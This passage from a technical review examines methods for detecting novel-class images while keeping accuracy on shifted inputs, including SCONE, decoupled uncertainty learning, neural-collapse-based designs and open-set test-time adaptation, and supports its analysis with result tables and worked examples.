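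| Images labelled | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SCONE) | 85.6% | 37.2% |
| 100 | 86.6% | 22.2% |
| 500 | 90.0% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.3% | 4.9% |
| 2,000 | 91.1% | 3.6% |

A hundred labels were enough to beat SCONE on both shifted accuracy and FPR95, and labels beyond a thousand added little. Having labels mattered more than carefully choosing which images to label, since labelling 1,000 images at random gave a shifted accuracy of 89.2% and an FPR95 of 9.5%, already far better than SCONE.

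In *AHA*, Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024) instead rank the wild images by a detection score and look for the point where an image is equally likely to be novel or from a known class. Each label gives only noisy evidence of where that point is, so they find it with a noise-tolerant binary search. They then use the rest of the labelling budget on images on either side of it. With a few hundred labels, the method averaged 90.0% shifted accuracy and 3.5% FPR95 across the five novel datasets, while SCONE averaged 84.1% and 19.3%.

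The two papers' results seem to conflict on which images to label. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* got better results from the images that looked most unfamiliar than from those near the usual 95% threshold. Bai, Zhang and Nowak found that the most unfamiliar images gave lower accuracy on shifted images, 85.4% against 87.6%. The mix of labels may explain this. In the first paper, the 100 most unfamiliar images included 57 shifted and 43 novel ones, while the images near the threshold included only 6 novel ones. In the second, the 500 most unfamiliar images included 413 novel and 87 shifted ones. AHA's selection had 219 shifted and 264 novel images, and gave 88.8% accuracy with an FPR95 of 4.7%. In both papers, the best practical selection included many images of both kinds.

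### Wild data that change over time

Deployment data also change from month to month. *Temp-SCONE* found that SCONE performs considerably worse when it moves to a new domain. Temp-SCONE adds a penalty when the network's confidence falls on clean images or rises on shifted ones from one time step to the next. On two datasets that evolve over time, CLEAR and YearBook, this improved both detection and accuracy on corrupted images. On a sequence of unrelated datasets, it did about as well as SCONE.

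The penalty needs separate confidence measurements for clean and shifted images, so the training algorithm loads the two groups separately at each step. Because real wild data would arrive mixed and unlabelled, engineers would first have to sort the images, which is much of the problem SCONE was meant to avoid.

*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) presents constrained training and selective labelling as parts of one research programme on wild data. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests WOODS outside the standard benchmarks, on photographs of plant diseases, and considers WOODS's assumptions about data the most realistic of the methods it studies. But its wild set combines held-out plant photographs with images from ImageNet-O, a set of objects outside ImageNet's classes. The set includes no deliberately shifted plant photographs, so the experiment doesn't test the situation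 in which WOODS did worst on CIFAR-10.

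## Separating detection from classification inside one network

In outlier exposure, energy fine-tuning and SCONE, the label and the detection score come from the same logits, so training that changes the score can also make the label wrong. One way to reduce this interference is to separate the kinds of uncertainty that a network represents and train only one of them on outliers. Another is to give detection its own output or layers.

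### Two predictions with the same average

A network can be unsure for different reasons. Data uncertainty arises when the input is ambiguous, such as a photograph so blurred that it could show either a car or a truck. Model uncertainty arises when the training set is too small to settle the network's weights. Distributional uncertainty arises when the input is unlike anything in the training data, as with the deer. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) credits Malinin and Gales (2018) with first separating the three.

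An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities, and a blurred car and a deer can both come out as 50% "car" and 50% "truck". To tell them apart, a network can instead output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If $\mu = (\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_K)$ is one such set, its density is

$$p(\mu \mid x) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_{k} \Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} \mu_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{k} \alpha_k,$$

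where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and the network supplies the positive parameters $\alpha_k$. The final prediction is the mean, which gives class $k$ a probability of $\alpha_k / \alpha_0$. The total $\alpha_0$ is called the strength.

Suppose the vehicle classifier gives one image parameters of 10, 1 and 1 for "car", "truck" and "bus", and another image 1, 0.1 and 0.1. The final prediction is 83%, 8% and 8% for both images. For the first image, nearly all the candidate sets of probabilities are close to that average, and fewer than 1% of them give "car" less than 50%. For the second image, the candidate sets vary widely, with about 40% of them giving "car" more than 99% and 13% giving it less than 50%.

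The entropy of the final prediction measures total uncertainty. It splits into the average entropy of the candidates, which is data uncertainty, and a remainder that measures how much they disagree, which is distributional uncertainty:

| Parameters | Total | Data | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A detector that uses the last column could reject the second image without any change in the predicted probabilities.

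Prior networks, the Bayesian method from the earlier comparison of outlier training, use Dirichlets but don't exploit this freedom. They are trained to produce a sharp Dirichlet on known images and a flat one, with every parameter equal to 1, on outliers. A flat Dirichlet has a mean of equal probabilities, so the target for outliers is much the same as in outlier exposure. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) adds that prior networks often produce indistinguishable outputs for novel images and misclassified known images.

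### How decoupled uncertainty learning works

Decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), the remedy that Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose for their sensitive-robust dilemma, starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it on outliers. It raises distributional uncertainty on them but penalises any change in the final prediction. Let $h(x)$ be the distributional uncertainty during fine-tuning and $h_0(x)$ its value beforehand, and let $p(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ be the corresponding class probabilities. In most of the experiments the loss is

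$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\lambda \max\big(0,\, h_0(x) + m - h(x)\big) + \gamma\, \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p_0(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second raises the uncertainty on each outlier until it exceeds its starting value by a margin $m$. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old predictions, which is zero only if they are identical. For example, if the network previously assigned an outlier a 90% probability of being a "car", this term encourages it to keep that prediction.

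DUL can preserve the wrong label on an outlier because no one will use the label of a rejected image. Training on outliers also affects cars in snow, but DUL should raise only the cars' distributional uncertainty and leave their labels unchanged.

Total uncertainty on the outliers stays constant while distributional uncertainty grows, so data uncertainty must fall, as in the table above. Zhang, Feng and colleagues observed this on texture photographs. When they left out the third term, all three quantities rose.

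They measure distributional uncertainty by the differential entropy of the Dirichlet, which is highest when the Dirichlet is flat and falls when the parameters drop below 1. The entropy is −3.0 for parameters of 10, 1 and 1, but −13.7 for 1, 0.1 and 0.1, so by this measure the second image is less uncertain. The measure works as intended if the parameters stay at 1 or above.

### Results for DUL

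These are the same tests that showed how much outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning reduce accuracy on inputs shifted by Gaussian noise. The last column gives the lowest FPR95 among the other methods compared, including post-hoc scores on the ordinary network.

| Known classes | Outliers | Ordinary, shifted accuracy | DUL, shifted accuracy | DUL, FPR95 | Best rival, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
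| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 87.35% | 88.01% | 5.89% | 3.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 87.35% | 87.93% | 6.87% | 7.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 55.95% | 56.27% | 12.49% | 9.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 55.95% | 56.19% | 23.32% | 24.99% |
| ImageNet-200 | Other 800 classes | 74.84% | 75.59% | 49.14% | 51.62% |

DUL kept the accuracy of the ordinary network in every row while lowering FPR95, often greatly. This is the best evidence so far that training on outliers need not reduce accuracy under shift. The small gains in accuracy are less certain because on CIFAR-100 they are well within the variation between runs.

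The averages also combine very different results on individual novel datasets. On CIFAR-100 with TIN-597 outliers, DUL wrongly accepted 65% of the Places365 scenes but under 4% of the resized scenes in LSUN-R.

On ImageNet-200, the best competing method scores images by the ordinary network's largest logit, without outlier training. Fine-tuning with DUL on images from 800 other classes improved on it by 2.5 points, but the resulting detector still accepted almost half of the novel images. The conflict between accuracy on shifted inputs and detection of new classes was already mild on this dataset, so the dataset is a weak test of whether DUL resolves it.

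### Whether the dilemma is gone

Zhang, Feng and colleagues say that the dilemma no longer appears with DUL. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet outliers, though, three rivals detect new classes better:

| Method | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| POEM | 78.9% | 3.3% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| Prior networks | 85.5% | 4.3% |
| DUL | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Each method in the table is more accurate than the one above it but somewhat worse at detection. DUL is therefore an attractive point on the frontier, but it doesn't beat the others on both measures. Someone who cares mostly about detecting deer could reasonably choose prior networks, which are 2.5 points less accurate than DUL but have an FPR95 that is 1.6 points lower. With TIN-597 outliers, however, DUL beats every rival on both measures.

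The researchers also added DUL's third term, which holds the final prediction fixed, to the two older methods. These results show the term's drawbacks more clearly.

| Training | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fine-tuning | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning with fixed predictions | 87.5% | 6.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Outlier exposure with fixed predictions | 87.4% | 29.6% |

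For outlier exposure, the trade-off came straight back. Accuracy recovered, but most of the gain in detection disappeared. This had to happen, because maximum softmax probability depends only on the final prediction, and a network can't both keep that prediction and flatten it. Energy can change while the probabilities stay fixed, so energy fine-tuning regained more than eight points of accuracy for less than three points of FPR95. (It also lost about a point of clean accuracy.)

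#### Whether the Dirichlet is needed

Energy fine-tuning with fixed predictions performs almost as well as DUL, which suggests that the Dirichlet contributes little beyond a score that can change without changing the predicted label.

The details of the ImageNet-200 experiments point the same way. There the parameters are $\alpha_k = e^{f_k(x)}$, with negative logits counted as zero, and the strength $\alpha_0$ stands in for differential entropy. If all the logits are positive, then

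$$\alpha_0 = \sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)} = e^{-E(x)},$$

so low strength is the same thing as high energy. Dividing every parameter by ten amounts to subtracting 2.3 from every logit, which raises the energy by 2.3 and leaves the softmax probabilities alone. In that setting, DUL is essentially energy fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the prediction.

Two of the published figures for CIFAR-10 can't come from the same Dirichlet outputs. On clean images after DUL, the differential entropy averages about −21 and the entropy of the final prediction averages 0.03. If the nine less likely classes have a total probability of $w$, the differential entropy is at most $9(1 + \log(w/9))$. An average of −21 therefore requires $w$ to average at least 0.31, which limits the average top probability to 69%. But an average prediction entropy of 0.03 requires an average top probability of at least 97%.

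The network must be converting its logits into probabilities in one way and into Dirichlet parameters in another. The results would fit if it used softmax for the probabilities and the same paper's rule for prior networks for the parameters, which sets negative logits to zero and adds 1. With a top logit of 18 and nine zeros, softmax gives the top class a probability of almost 1, while the differential entropy is −21.0. Using two conversions doesn't undermine the measured results, but it means they support training a separate score with the prediction held fixed more than they support the Bayesian explanation of why that works.

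#### What the comparison with SCONE can show

In the same experiments, SCONE had a shifted accuracy of 78.8% and an FPR95 of 7.0% on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet outliers, worse than DUL on both. Zhang, Feng and colleagues conclude that a good balance can be hard to find with SCONE. But they assumed that no shifted images were available for fine-tuning, and SCONE was designed to learn from such images.

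Without shifted images, SCONE differs little from WOODS, which got 80.1% and 7.1%. The margin may also have been too small. The researchers list it as 1, which may correspond to −1 in Bai and colleagues' notation. In the original experiments, that setting raised accuracy by less than three points.

On CIFAR-100 with ImageNet outliers, SCONE's accuracy on shifted inputs was 56.7%, slightly higher than DUL's, but its FPR95 was 47.6% and varied by about 15 points between runs. The comparison is fair for an engineer who has only auxiliary outliers, and DUL is the better choice in that case. It doesn't show which method is better for an engineer with a winter's worth of unlabelled footage.

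DUL also depends on outliers, a limitation that Zhang, Feng and colleagues acknowledge but consider minor. The choice of outliers still matters. DUL's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 nearly doubled when TIN-597 replaced the ImageNet images.

### Other corruptions

The results so far are all for Gaussian noise. The appendix to the DUL paper also reports error rates averaged over 15 corruptions, comparing DUL with the other methods trained on outliers.

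| Test images | Ordinary | DUL, ImageNet outliers | DUL, TIN-597 outliers | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23.6% | 23.7% | 24.1% | 25.9–32.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 48.0% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 47.9–56.8% |
| ImageNet-C, 200 classes | 57.9% | 56.9% | not applicable | 57.0–58.5% |

DUL preserves accuracy across this range but doesn't noticeably improve it. Its consistency on individual corruptions is more impressive than its averages, because its error stayed close to the ordinary network's even where outlier exposure did the most damage. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet outliers, that corruption was glass blur, where DUL's error was 42.8%, against 42.4% for the ordinary network. With TIN-597 outliers, it was JPEG compression, where DUL's error was 18.7%, against 18.6%.

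There are exceptions. On the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, which is much harder than the noise in the main test, the ordinary network's error was 53.4% and DUL's was 53.5% with ImageNet outliers. POEM and prior networks had lower errors, 47.5% and 50.2%. Both had been less accurate than the ordinary network under the main test's noise, so the strength of a corruption can change which method looks best. Both were also trained from scratch, which may explain part of the difference.

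### Correct labels on images the detector may reject

The results above measure labelling and detection separately, so they don't show how often DUL both labels a noisy image correctly and accepts it. The same appendix gives some relevant figures for CIFAR-10 images with increasing noise, from networks fine-tuned on ImageNet outliers with and without DUL's regularisation. The highest possible differential entropy for ten classes is −12.8.

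| Noise variance | Prediction entropy, without DUL | Prediction entropy, with DUL | Differential entropy, without DUL | Differential entropy, with DUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −21.3 | −21.2 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 0.48 | −15.6 | −17.0 |
| 6 | 1.93 | 0.77 | −13.7 | −15.5 |
| 10 | 2.28 | 1.14 | −12.9 | −14.6 |

DUL keeps the final prediction much more definite, which fits its better accuracy. But its detection score also rises on noisy images of known classes. At a noise variance of 4, slightly below the 5 used in the main test, the score is already halfway between its value on clean images and the maximum. With a threshold set on clean images, the detector might well reject many of the noisy images that the classifier labels correctly, though Zhang, Feng and colleagues don't report how many.

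They present this combination of low total uncertainty and high distributional uncertainty on shifted images as the intended outcome. It is good if someone still looks at the label of a flagged image, but if flagging the snowy car hands control back to the driver, the preserved label is of no use.

Other work gives further reason to doubt that separating kinds of uncertainty stays reliable when inputs change. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) altered images slightly to fool Dirichlet-based detectors. The alterations made novel images look known and known images look novel, and every model's performance fell quickly as the alterations grew. This is a worst case, because natural changes such as snow aren't designed to fool a detector. *Position* (2026) argues more generally that the usual division into model and data uncertainty gives unstable signals under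 distribution change, because predictive uncertainty combines doubt about the class with doubt about whether the input belongs to the domain.

### A separate output for detection

A more direct solution is to give the network an extra output that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image belongs to one of the known classes. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that this output is a powerful detector if it is trained together with the classifier and shares its features. It also found that outlier exposure implicitly combines the probability that an image is known with an estimate of which class it belongs to if it is.

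A short calculation shows what combining them does. Suppose outlier exposure trains on equal numbers of known images and outliers with equal weight. The output that minimises its loss is then the average of the targets for images like $x$:

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\, p(k \mid x, \text{known}) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}.$$

Suppose a photo of a car is so snowy that half the training images resembling it are outliers, so $q(x) = 0.5$. If the photo shows a known class, the probability that it is a car is 98%. With ten classes, outlier exposure should give "car" a probability of $0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.54$. A network with a separate output for detection can output the 98% and the 50% separately. An engineer can then choose how to use each, for example by showing the driver the likely label along with a warning.

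The separation is still incomplete because both outputs share features. Training the discriminator can change those features in ways that harm the classification of snowy cars. Freezing the classifier and training only the discriminator would guarantee the same labels as before, but the discriminator could then use only information already in the frozen features.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues say that their theory doesn't directly apply to networks with extra branches, and suggest analysing these networks in terms of feature learning. They prefer DUL because it can fine-tune any trained model, whereas detectors with extra branches must be retrained from scratch. Their experiments don't include any such detectors, so how DUL compares with them in accuracy on shifted inputs is an open question.

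### Neural collapse

If shared features cause the trade-off, detection and generalisation might need different layers. Research on this idea centres on neural collapse, which *NECO* (2023) describes as a state in which the variation within each class almost disappears and the class averages are as far apart as possible.

The complete pattern has four parts:

- The features of each class gather around a single average.
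- The class averages, measured from their common centre, are equally long and equally far apart. With three classes they point 120 degrees away from each other. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.
- The weights of the final layer line up with the class averages.
- The classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest average.

Researchers usually measure the first part. If $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of features within classes, $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class averages, and $C$ the number of classes, then

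$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{trace}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Lower values mean stronger collapse. With a single feature and two classes whose averages are −1 and 1, a within-class variance of 1 gives an NC1 of 0.5, and a variance of 0.04 gives 0.02.

Collapse can help a detector because tight clusters leave more empty space between them. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) builds a post-hoc detector on the observation that features of known inputs form clusters, while those of novel inputs deviate from them. But collapse also discards information that doesn't help separate the known classes. If every car ends up at the same point, the features can no longer be used to distinguish a taxi from a van.

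The discarded information sometimes matters for detection too. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) reports that leading feature-based detectors can detect novel images that differ subtly in meaning, yet miss sensor noise and simple images that differ in structure. It attributes this to neural collapse. Its remedy splits the features into directions that carry class information and the rest, and uses both to score an image. This cut FPR95 from 31.3% to 2.3% on simple images and raised AUROC from 79.7% to 94.9% on Gaussian noise. A detector more sensitive to noise might also reject more noisy photographs of familiar objects, which is the full-spectrum problem again.

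### Using different layers for different tasks

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, trained VGG17, a convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet classes, measured collapse in each layer, and tested the layers on four other datasets. Layers with stronger collapse detected novel images better but were worse starting points for learning new tasks. NC1, a measure that falls as collapse gets stronger, had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error.

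"Generalisation" here means transfer to *new* classes, whereas the rest of this literature uses it to mean accuracy on old classes in new conditions, with no further training. To measure transfer error, the researchers froze the network, trained a new classifier on its features using labelled images of new classes, such as species of flowers, and counted the mistakes. The correlations are therefore only indirect evidence about the trade-off between classifying snowy cars and detecting deer. They also come from layers at different depths, which differ in much besides collapse, so they can't establish that collapse is the cause.

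#### An encoder that spreads out and a projector that collapses

The researchers concluded that no single set of features can serve both accuracy on shifted inputs and detection of new classes, so they divided the network. The main part, the encoder, is meant to avoid collapse, while a small block after it, the projector, is meant to collapse strongly. A final layer turns the projector's output into logits.

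To keep the encoder's features spread out, they add an entropy term to the loss. If every class shrinks to a point, the differential entropy of the features goes to minus infinity, so rewarding high entropy discourages complete collapse. They estimate the entropy from distances between neighbours in each training batch. With features $\bar{z}_n$ scaled to unit length and $N$ images in the batch, the extra loss is

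$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \neq n} \lVert \bar{z}_n - \bar{z}_i \rVert.$$

An image adds 2.3 to the sum if its nearest neighbour is 0.1 away, but only 0.7 if the neighbour is 0.5 away. A batch of 512 images from 100 classes has about five images per class, so an image's nearest neighbour will often be from the same class. The term therefore mainly pushes apart images that collapse would merge.

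The projector has two layers whose weights follow the simplex arrangement and stay frozen during training. Scaling its output to unit length encourages further collapse. Harun and colleagues also use label smoothing because it intensified collapse in earlier work.

The table compares the result with ordinary versions of three networks, averaged over eight datasets. Detection error is FPR95 with energy as the score.

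| Network | Transfer error, ordinary | Transfer error, new method | Detection error, ordinary | Detection error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 49.54% | 41.85% | 94.92% | 65.10% |
| ResNet-18 | 49.42% | 47.72% | 97.40% | 69.70% |
| ViT-Tiny | 52.68% | 52.63% | 90.17% | 83.16% |

Both errors fell for every network without auxiliary outliers, and clean accuracy dropped by less than one point. Within VGG17, each part is good at its own task and poor at the other. The encoder alone had a detection error of 87.6%, and the projector alone had a transfer error of 66.4%.

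However, the baselines are very weak detectors. Random scoring would accept 95% of novel images at this threshold, so the ordinary VGG17 is no better than chance and the ordinary ResNet-18 is worse. Label smoothing may partly explain this, since the researchers used it in all their models and it tends to harm scores based on logits. A distance score on the ordinary networks would have been a stronger baseline.

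Some of the images counted as novel belong to classes the network was trained on. The 100 training classes include Chihuahuas and boxers, which are also breeds in Oxford Pets, one of the eight datasets of novel images. ImageNet-R, another of the eight, presumably shares some classes with the 100 too, so a detector that rejects a drawing of a known class is scored as correct.

#### Which parts of the method matter

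Harun and colleagues changed one part of the VGG17 design at a time:

| Version | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.85% | 65.10% |
| No entropy term | 44.56% | 67.46% |
| Batch instead of group normalisation | 51.96% | 69.47% |
| Trainable projector | 39.38% | 74.00% |
| Frozen final layer | 57.42% | 69.49% |

Using group normalisation instead of batch normalisation in the encoder improved transfer the most. Batch normalisation rescales features using averages over a batch of training images, while group normalisation uses each image alone. With batch normalisation, the rest of the method had a higher transfer error than the ordinary network. The entropy term, which gets most of the theoretical attention, contributed less than three points to the improvement.

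Freezing the projector lowered detection error by almost nine points but raised transfer error by 2.5 points, so this setting still involves a trade-off even though the network separates detection from classification.

The correlation between collapse and detection across layers is a rough guide at best, since more collapse doesn't always improve detection. Freezing the final layer in the simplex arrangement increased collapse in the projector, lowering its NC1 from 0.39 to 0.09, but made detection worse. The new ViT-Tiny detected novel images better than the ordinary one despite a slightly higher NC1.

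#### What this means for a snowy car

The design separates detection from transfer, but not from classification. Harun and colleagues use the whole network, including the projector, both to label known images and to detect novel ones. The network would therefore use the collapsed features to label a snowy car. The encoder's more varied features would help only if someone trained a new classifier on them.

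It is also unclear whether collapse hurts accuracy on shifted inputs. *NECO* cites the original work on neural collapse as linking it to better generalisation and to robustness against adversarial changes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), however, concludes that collapse is mainly a feature of optimisation and that collapse on the training data can harm many kinds of generalisation. A network that maps every car to one point might map snowy cars there too, or it might have discarded the features needed to recognise them. A simple test would be to measure the accuracy of classifiers on the encoder and on the projector with corrupted images of the 100 known classes.

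## Adapting to a shift at test time when new classes also appear

If engineers have no footage of snow when the first storm arrives, they can't retrain on stored wild data. Test-time adaptation updates the network on the unlabelled images it is classifying. Early methods assumed that all these images belong to known classes. If a deer, which is a new class, appears in the same batch as the snowy cars, these methods adapt the network to the deer too.

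### How Tent updates a network

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed a method that much later work builds on. It changes only the batch normalisation layers, which process each channel $x$ as

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

An ordinary network uses a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the training data. Tent recalculates both from the current test batch. It then takes a gradient step on the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ to lower the average entropy of the predictions. The network labels each batch before this step, so each update affects only later batches.

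Recomputing the normalization statistics on the test batch can undo a simple shift. If snow lowers a channel by 3 on every image, subtracting the batch's own mean removes the change. Lowering the entropy of the predictions can help further because confident predictions are more often correct, even on corrupted images. On the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the new statistics raised accuracy from 59.2% to 82.7%, and Tent, which also lowers entropy, reached 85.7%. But Tent can also reinforce mistakes. When it adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to house numbers, accuracy fell from 28.7% to 20.2%.

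### One update on a snowy car and a deer

Suppose a batch contains the snowy car from earlier, with logits of 6, 3 and 2, and the deer, with logits of 6.5, 5 and 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, let Tent adjust a single scale $s$ that multiplies every logit and starts at 1. The slope of an image's entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial s} = -s\,\text{Var}_p(f),$$

where the variance weights each logit by the probability of its class. It is 0.65 for the car and 0.57 for the deer, so both images push the scale up. A gradient step of size 0.33 on their average entropy raises $s$ to about 1.2.

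| | Top probability | Entropy | Detection score (negative energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy car, before | 94% | 0.27 | 6.1 |
| Snowy car, after | 97% | 0.17 | 7.2 |
| Deer, before | 80% | 0.58 | 6.7 |
| Deer, after | 85% | 0.47 | 8.0 |

With the earlier threshold of 7, the detector rejected both images before the update and accepts both after it. A single scale can't change which logit is largest, but the real method adjusts each channel separately, so it can also correct labels.

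Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, found much the same effect in a real network. As the network adapted to a mixture of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and corrupted images of house numbers, the feature vectors of all inputs grew longer.

Inputs from new classes also distort the batch statistics. Suppose half the batch is cars and half is deer, a new class. If the deer's average on some channel is 2 below the cars' average, the batch mean is 1 too low for the cars.

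### Filtering out suspected novel inputs

*Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to study this problem, known as open-set test-time adaptation. Half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from photographs of house numbers, with the same corruption applied to both. Each round went through 15 corruptions in sequence, and the network was never reset.

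To address this, they filter the images used for the entropy step. They keep a copy of the original network and note the class it predicts for each image. If the adapted network gives that class a lower probability than the original did, they leave the image out. For example, they would leave out an image that the original network called a "car" with 70% probability if the adapted network gave "car" only 60%.

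This works because all the images share the same weights. Correctly labelled images tend to push the weights in similar directions, so their confidence rises together. Mislabelled and novel images often push in other directions, but the majority outweighs them. The filter can still fail. It would keep the deer in the worked example because its confidence rose.

This table gives accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

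| Adaptation | Known inputs only, 1 round | With novel inputs, 1 round | Known inputs only, 50 rounds | With novel inputs, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| New statistics only | 85.5% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 84.3% |
| Tent | 87.4% | 72.2% | 54.2% | 14.8% |
| Tent with the filter | 87.6% | 85.1% | 85.9% | 84.2% |

Most of the harm comes from the entropy step. Novel inputs lowered accuracy by about one point when only the statistics changed, but by 15 points with Tent, which also minimizes entropy. The filter prevented nearly all of this loss. But after 50 rounds with novel inputs, Tent with the filter did no better than updating the statistics alone, so the filter's main benefit over a long deployment was to prevent damage from the entropy step.

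The filter also helped on street scenes, where a network labels every pixel and some objects, such as guardrails, belong to no training class. Across four datasets, Tent raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 41.3% to 45.5% after one round, but the overlap fell to 33.1% after ten. With the filter, it was still 44.7% after ten rounds.

Filtering protects accuracy better than it protects detection of new classes. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) varied the ratio of novel to known inputs from 0.25 to 1.75. With the filter, accuracy stayed above 83%, but detection AUROC was between 69% and 75%, compared with 78% for the unadapted network. *STAMP* (2024), which stores reliable images in a memory and adapts on them, showed a similar pattern.

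A different detection score recovers some of this loss. Lee, Das and colleagues also used the change in confidence as a score on a network that Tent had adapted for 50 rounds. This score separated correctly labelled known images from novel ones with an AUROC of 83.5%, compared with 56.3% for energy.

### Raising the entropy of suspected novel inputs

Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, use the suspected novel inputs instead of discarding them. Their method, UniEnt, measures the angle between an image's features in the original network and the final-layer weights for each class. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the best match for each image in the batch, and treats images that probably belong to the lower curve as novel. The network then minimises

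$$L = H_{\text{known}} - \lambda_1 H_{\text{novel}} - \lambda_2 H(\bar{p}),$$

where the first two entropies are averages over the suspected known and novel images. The last is the entropy of the batch's average prediction $\bar{p}$, which discourages the network from giving every image the same label.

Studies of this problem set the FPR95 threshold to accept 95% of *shifted* known inputs. A low value therefore means that a detector can accept most snowy cars while rejecting most deer, although finding that threshold in practice would take labelled snowy images. These are Gao and colleagues' results, with energy as the score and equal numbers of known and novel inputs:

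| Adaptation | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.9% | 79.5% | 53.3% | 60.6% | 95.0% |
| New statistics only | 84.2% | 80.4% | 76.8% | 57.2% | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| Tent | 79.4% | 65.4% | 95.9% | 54.7% | 65.0% | 94.8% |
| Lee, Das and colleagues' filter | 84.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 60.0% | 75.4% | 82.8% |
| Tent, UniEnt's filter only | 85.0% | 81.8% | 68.9% | 59.3% | 86.1% | 63.7% |
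| Tent, full UniEnt | 84.3% | 92.3% | 36.7% | 59.1% | 89.3% | 51.1% |

On CIFAR-10-C, Tent made the detector slightly worse than random scoring at this threshold. UniEnt's filter alone improved both accuracy and detection over the unadapted network. Raising the entropy of suspected novel inputs then lowered FPR95 by another 32 points and reduced accuracy by less than one point.

The trade-off returns when the weight $\lambda_2$ changes. On CIFAR-100-C, raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowered FPR95 from 60.3% to 25.3% but also lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 56.6%. Changing $\lambda_1$ over the same range had little effect, which is odd because $\lambda_1$ controls the entropy of suspected novel inputs in the formula. The two labels may be swapped in the paper, or the average-prediction term may matter more for detection than its purpose suggests.

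### Why the two entropy goals still interfere

Lowering entropy on known inputs and raising it on novel ones works only if the network can tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues tested how well simple scores do this. Even with the best threshold, chosen using the true answers, entropy sorted only 76% of inputs correctly on CIFAR-10-C and 67% on ImageNet-C. Adaptation then makes the network less certain about the wrongly sorted known images and more confident about the wrongly sorted novel ones.

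Their method, ROSETTA, replaces the term that raises entropy. A logit depends on the length of the feature vector and on its angle to the class weights. ROSETTA turns the features of suspected known images towards the average for their predicted class, which can raise confidence without making the features longer. It also shrinks the features of suspected novel images.

Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy holds steady as the weight on detection rises, but their results show a small drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, adding the shrinking term lowered FPR95 from 65.7% to 29.9% and accuracy from 85.7% to 84.3%. For most purposes, the improvement in detection outweighs the loss in accuracy.

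Detection remains poor on larger problems. The next table shows results from the same paper, with corrupted ImageNet-O images as the novel inputs. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Adaptation | Tiny-ImageNet-C accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | ImageNet-C accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 53.8% | 93.4% | 28.2% | 49.6% | 94.7% |
| New statistics only | 37.0% | 61.1% | 90.9% | 43.6% | 55.9% | 93.4% |
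| Tent | 29.0% | 49.8% | 96.0% | 45.8% | 51.3% | 96.5% |
| Tent with UniEnt | 37.2% | 63.9% | 89.7% | 47.5% | 56.3% | 95.2% |
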